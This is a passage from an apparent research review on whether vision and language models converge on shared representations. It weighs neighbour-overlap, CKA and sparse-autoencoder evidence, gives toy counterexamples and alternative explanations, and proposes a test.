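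Shi and colleagues measured the rank correlation between CKA and language-model size in four families, averaged over 17 vision models:

| Language models | Before calibration | After calibrating the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When they instead fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of each network, the calibrated trend kept its sign in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

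Their evidence does not establish global convergence either. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA have only three sizes each, too few for statistical significance. Shi and colleagues had predicted that calibrating every pair of layers before taking the maximum would preserve the LLaMA-1 trend, but it reversed again, to −0.88. A simpler normalisation of the vectors also reversed the BLOOMZ trends at the middle layer, from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap.

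### Shared relations and shared distances

Neighbour overlap differs from CKA in being local rather than global and in ignoring exact distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates these two differences with a global measure that also ignores exact distances. For each model, the measure connects all the pictures in a minimum spanning tree, the network of links with the smallest total length. It then counts the links that two models share.

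On the same kind of vision–language pairs, the overlap between trees grew with model size even after calibration. You and colleagues then gave each shared link or neighbour a weight of

exp(−|log(D_A/D_B)| / τ),

where D_A and D_B are its rescaled lengths in the two models and a smaller τ demands closer agreement. At τ = 0.1, a 10% difference in length reduces the weight to 0.39. The average score at that setting fell to 39% of its original value for neighbours and 35% for trees. At τ = 0.01 it fell to about 6% for both, and the growth with model size also weakened. You and colleagues conclude that models converge on which pictures are related, both locally and globally, but much less on how far apart they are.

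The global part of this conclusion is less certain, because a minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each picture to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links shared between models. You and colleagues' tree and neighbour scores have a rank correlation of 0.968, which also suggests that the two measures largely overlap. The other links matched more often than expected by chance in at least 93% of model pairs, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that this agreement grew with model size.

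### Close neighbours in larger collections

The neighbour score measures finer similarities when the set of pictures is larger. In a set of 1,024, the ten pictures nearest to one of a terrier may include other dogs, wolves and sheep. In a set of millions, all ten may show terriers in the same pose, so two models have to agree on much smaller differences to score well.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) compared DINOv2 with a language model in *Back into Plato's Cave*. The overlap between the two models' sets of 10 nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 among 1,024 pictures to 0.008 among 15 million. It stayed stable when the number of neighbours was kept at 1% of the collection. They conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but not fine detail.

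Agreement between vision models declines much less than agreement between vision and language models. As the collection grew to a million pictures, the overlap between vision models, including DINOv2 and CLIP, fell by at most half, while the overlap between DINOv2 and the language model fell about fiftyfold at k = 1. Shi and colleagues found the same contrast on collections of 256 to 16,384 pictures. At their typical rates of decline, about 42% of the overlap between vision models remains after this 64-fold increase, but only 9% of the overlap between vision and language models.

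Some of the agreement between vision models is about which pictures within a category are similar. When Koepke and colleagues used 20 ImageNet pictures per class, pairs of vision models shared between 73% and 82% of their ten nearest neighbours. If each model picked ten of the other 19 pictures in the class at random, they would share about 53%. Mahner and colleagues had too few pictures per category to test this.

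Agreement between models still depends on how they are trained. Shi and colleagues trained small image networks with two contrastive losses, one of them the softmax type that CLIP uses. In theory, given enough data, networks trained with the two losses can rank distances in the same order while the distances themselves differ. In a small idealised model, reaching that point took about 17 billion examples. In real networks trained on 500,000 images, all 64 pairs of networks trained with different losses disagreed even on which images were neighbours.

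### From neighbours to features

Neighbour scores and dictionaries measure different things. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) separates the hypothesis that models converge on a common representation from the hypothesis that this representation is sparse. Dictionary methods rely on both hypotheses.

Two models can agree on every neighbour and every distance but have dictionaries with different features. Suppose two models represent four pictures as follows:

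| Picture | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Red ball | (1, 1) | (0.71, 0) |
| Red box | (1, 0) | (0, 0.71) |
| Green ball | (0, 1) | (0, −0.71) |
| Green box | (0, 0) | (−0.71, 0) |

In both models, the four pictures form a square with sides of length 1, so neighbour overlap and CKA are perfect. An SAE for model A might learn one feature for red and one for balls, while an SAE for model B might learn one feature for each picture. Both dictionaries reconstruct the pictures exactly, but the red feature's best match in model B has a correlation of only 0.58.

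A joint dictionary could still describe both models perfectly with one shared code, even when separate SAEs find different features. Model B's square is a rotated copy of model A's, so a decoder with suitable directions and an offset can rebuild model B's vectors from the code for red and ball.

The features also have different effects when removed. Subtracting red from model A's red ball gives exactly the vector of a green ball, while subtracting the red-ball feature in model B gives the centre of the square, which is equally far from all four pictures. Either dictionary could describe either model, so deciding which set of features a model relies on requires knowing how its later layers use these directions.

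Features can also match perfectly when nearest neighbours differ. Suppose both models have features for red and ball, but red has a coefficient of 3 in model A and 1 in model B, while ball has 1 in model A and 3 in model B. The nearest neighbour of the red ball is then the red box in model A and the green ball in model B. For k = 1, the neighbour overlap is zero for all four pictures, although each feature has an activation cosine of 1 with its counterpart.

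Superposition can hide shared features from CKA as well. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, calculate what happens when two models store the same n uncorrelated features in m dimensions, each in its own random arrangement. Their expected CKA is roughly

m / (m + n).

With 6,144 features in 768 dimensions, this is only 0.11. Two models with identical features can score lower than two that share only some features but compress them less.

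Liu and colleagues also trained joint SAEs on class tokens from DINO and CLIP. In most comparisons, one model's sparse code predicted the other model's activations better than the first model's raw activations did. This is consistent with superposition but weak evidence for it, because the code had been trained to reconstruct both models' activations. The code also had twice as many entries as the raw activation vector, which gives a linear regression more predictors.

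### Four claims about shared representations

These examples show why "vision models share features" can mean several things. Four claims need different evidence:

| Claim | Relevant evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Encoders give pictures the same neighbours | Overlap between DINOv2 and CLIP | A comparison with retrained copies of each encoder |
| One sparse code can describe several encoders | Universal SAEs and SPARC | A control with an untrained encoder |
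| Separate analyses find matching features | Neurons, video concepts and the dimensions of 162 models | SAEs trained separately on CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2 |
| Matching features have the same effect | Li's removal of features in DINOv2 and SigLIP | A test between different encoders |

The evidence is strongest for shared neighbours, which can be measured without a dictionary. The evidence for a common code is fairly good, because a universal SAE's code from one encoder explains some of the variance in the others. The shared input images may account for part of this. SPARC's higher scores are weaker evidence because it selects features jointly.

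The claim that separate analyses find the same features is closest to what people usually mean by shared features. Mahner and colleagues support it for broad properties such as food and plants, but not for thousands of detailed features. The claim about effects calls for caution because Li found that many strong matches failed the removal test even within one encoder, and matches between different encoders may fail more often.

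Features can also fail to match because of the analysis. Shi and colleagues illustrate this with linear autoencoders, simple networks that compress and rebuild their input without a sparsity rule. Runs with different random starts and training samples found the same subspace once they had enough data, but without a further constraint, none of the 48 pairs at any finite sample size met the standard for agreement on neighbours or distances. Adding weight decay, a penalty on large weights, made agreement reliable. Shi and colleagues expect something similar for SAEs but have not tested it. Such a result would fit the shared subspaces that Gerasimov and colleagues found in GPT-2.

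### Other explanations for agreement

Encoders could share features because they learned from similar pictures. DINOv2's training data includes ImageNet-like images, and the web collections used to train CLIP and SigLIP probably contain many of the same subjects. Koepke and colleagues consider it unsurprising that models trained on overlapping internet data broadly agree on categories.

Some evidence suggests that this is not the full explanation. Huh and colleagues cite a 2015 experiment by Lenc and Vedaldi, who joined the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a learned linear map. A network trained on ImageNet and one trained on scenes worked well together. But both datasets contain ordinary photographs, and a learned map shows that the networks' information is compatible, not that their features are the same. A better test would be to train several copies of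 one encoder on datasets with different amounts of overlap, keeping everything else the same.

The pictures used to train the SAEs are a separate source of agreement. The universal SAE and GB-SAE comparisons both trained their dictionaries on ImageNet. If a third of the pictures show animals, a dictionary can reduce its error considerably by learning animal features, whatever else the encoder represents. Features for medical scans or handwriting may never appear. The universal SAE's features also worked reasonably well on portraits and textures, but a dictionary trained on those pictures might contain different features. Researchers could test the effect of the training pictures by training CLIP's SAE on one collection and DINOv2's on another, then matching their features on a third.

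Similar architectures could also explain some of the agreement between models, since CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2 are usually vision transformers. Mahner and colleagues' untrained networks agreed with one another, but mostly not on the dimensions that trained models share. Trained models with quite different architectures also share neurons and dimensions, so architecture is unlikely to explain all of the agreement.

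Joint dictionaries may contain shared features because their training loss rewards them, rather than because the models have converged. This is the most direct alternative explanation for joint dictionaries, but it does not apply to separately trained dictionaries or to neighbour scores.

Researchers' choices may also contribute to convergence. Huh and colleagues note that people design models to imitate human abilities and favour methods that run well on existing hardware. Models could therefore become more alike even if other good representations exist.

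### The arguments on both sides

Defenders of the convergence hypothesis can point out that DINOv2 and CLIP agree on which pictures are close neighbours, even among a million, although only CLIP learned from captions. Training also produces shared dimensions that random networks lack. The most common measurement problems, which are variation between SAE seeds, inconsistent splitting of features and superposition, can all make two encoders with the same features look different, so a low matching score would be weak evidence against the hypothesis. Defenders can also argue that most SAE studies of vision use fairly small encoders, while the hypothesis predicts the closest agreement between the most capable ones.

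Sceptics can answer that this makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because its supporters can attribute any disagreement to noise or insufficient scale. The features that recur most reliably are also frequent, so they may reflect little more than the common subjects of photographs. Nobody has shown that encoders share most of their rare features. The evidence that larger models share more features is also weak. Model size was almost unrelated to universality among the 162 models, and the proportion of shared neurons fell with size in the 2026 study by Dravid and colleagues, although superposition could explain part of the decline.

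Some critics object to the inference that features reflect reality because different models share them. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises what philosophers call the disjunction problem. If a feature is active on dogs and sometimes on wolves, it might represent "dog" and activate on wolves in error, or it might represent "dog or wolf". Correlations between models cannot distinguish these possibilities, because all the models may respond to wolves in the same way. The paper suggests examining how a model uses the representation in a task, which is closer to removing features than to comparing their activity. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models have become more alike but finds the Platonic interpretation unmotivated. It argues that the supposed endpoint of convergence, a probability distribution over events, is not a representation, so representations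 cannot converge on it.

Researchers could use dictionaries to test the disputed trend directly. They could train separate SAEs, with several seeds and equal settings, on small, medium and large versions of CLIP and DINOv2. At each size, they would match features between the two models on pictures that neither SAE had seen, then divide the matching score by the agreement between seeds. The hypothesis predicts that this ratio rises with size, including for rare features. If it stayed flat while both encoders became more capable, variation between SAE seeds could not plausibly explain the lack of a rise.
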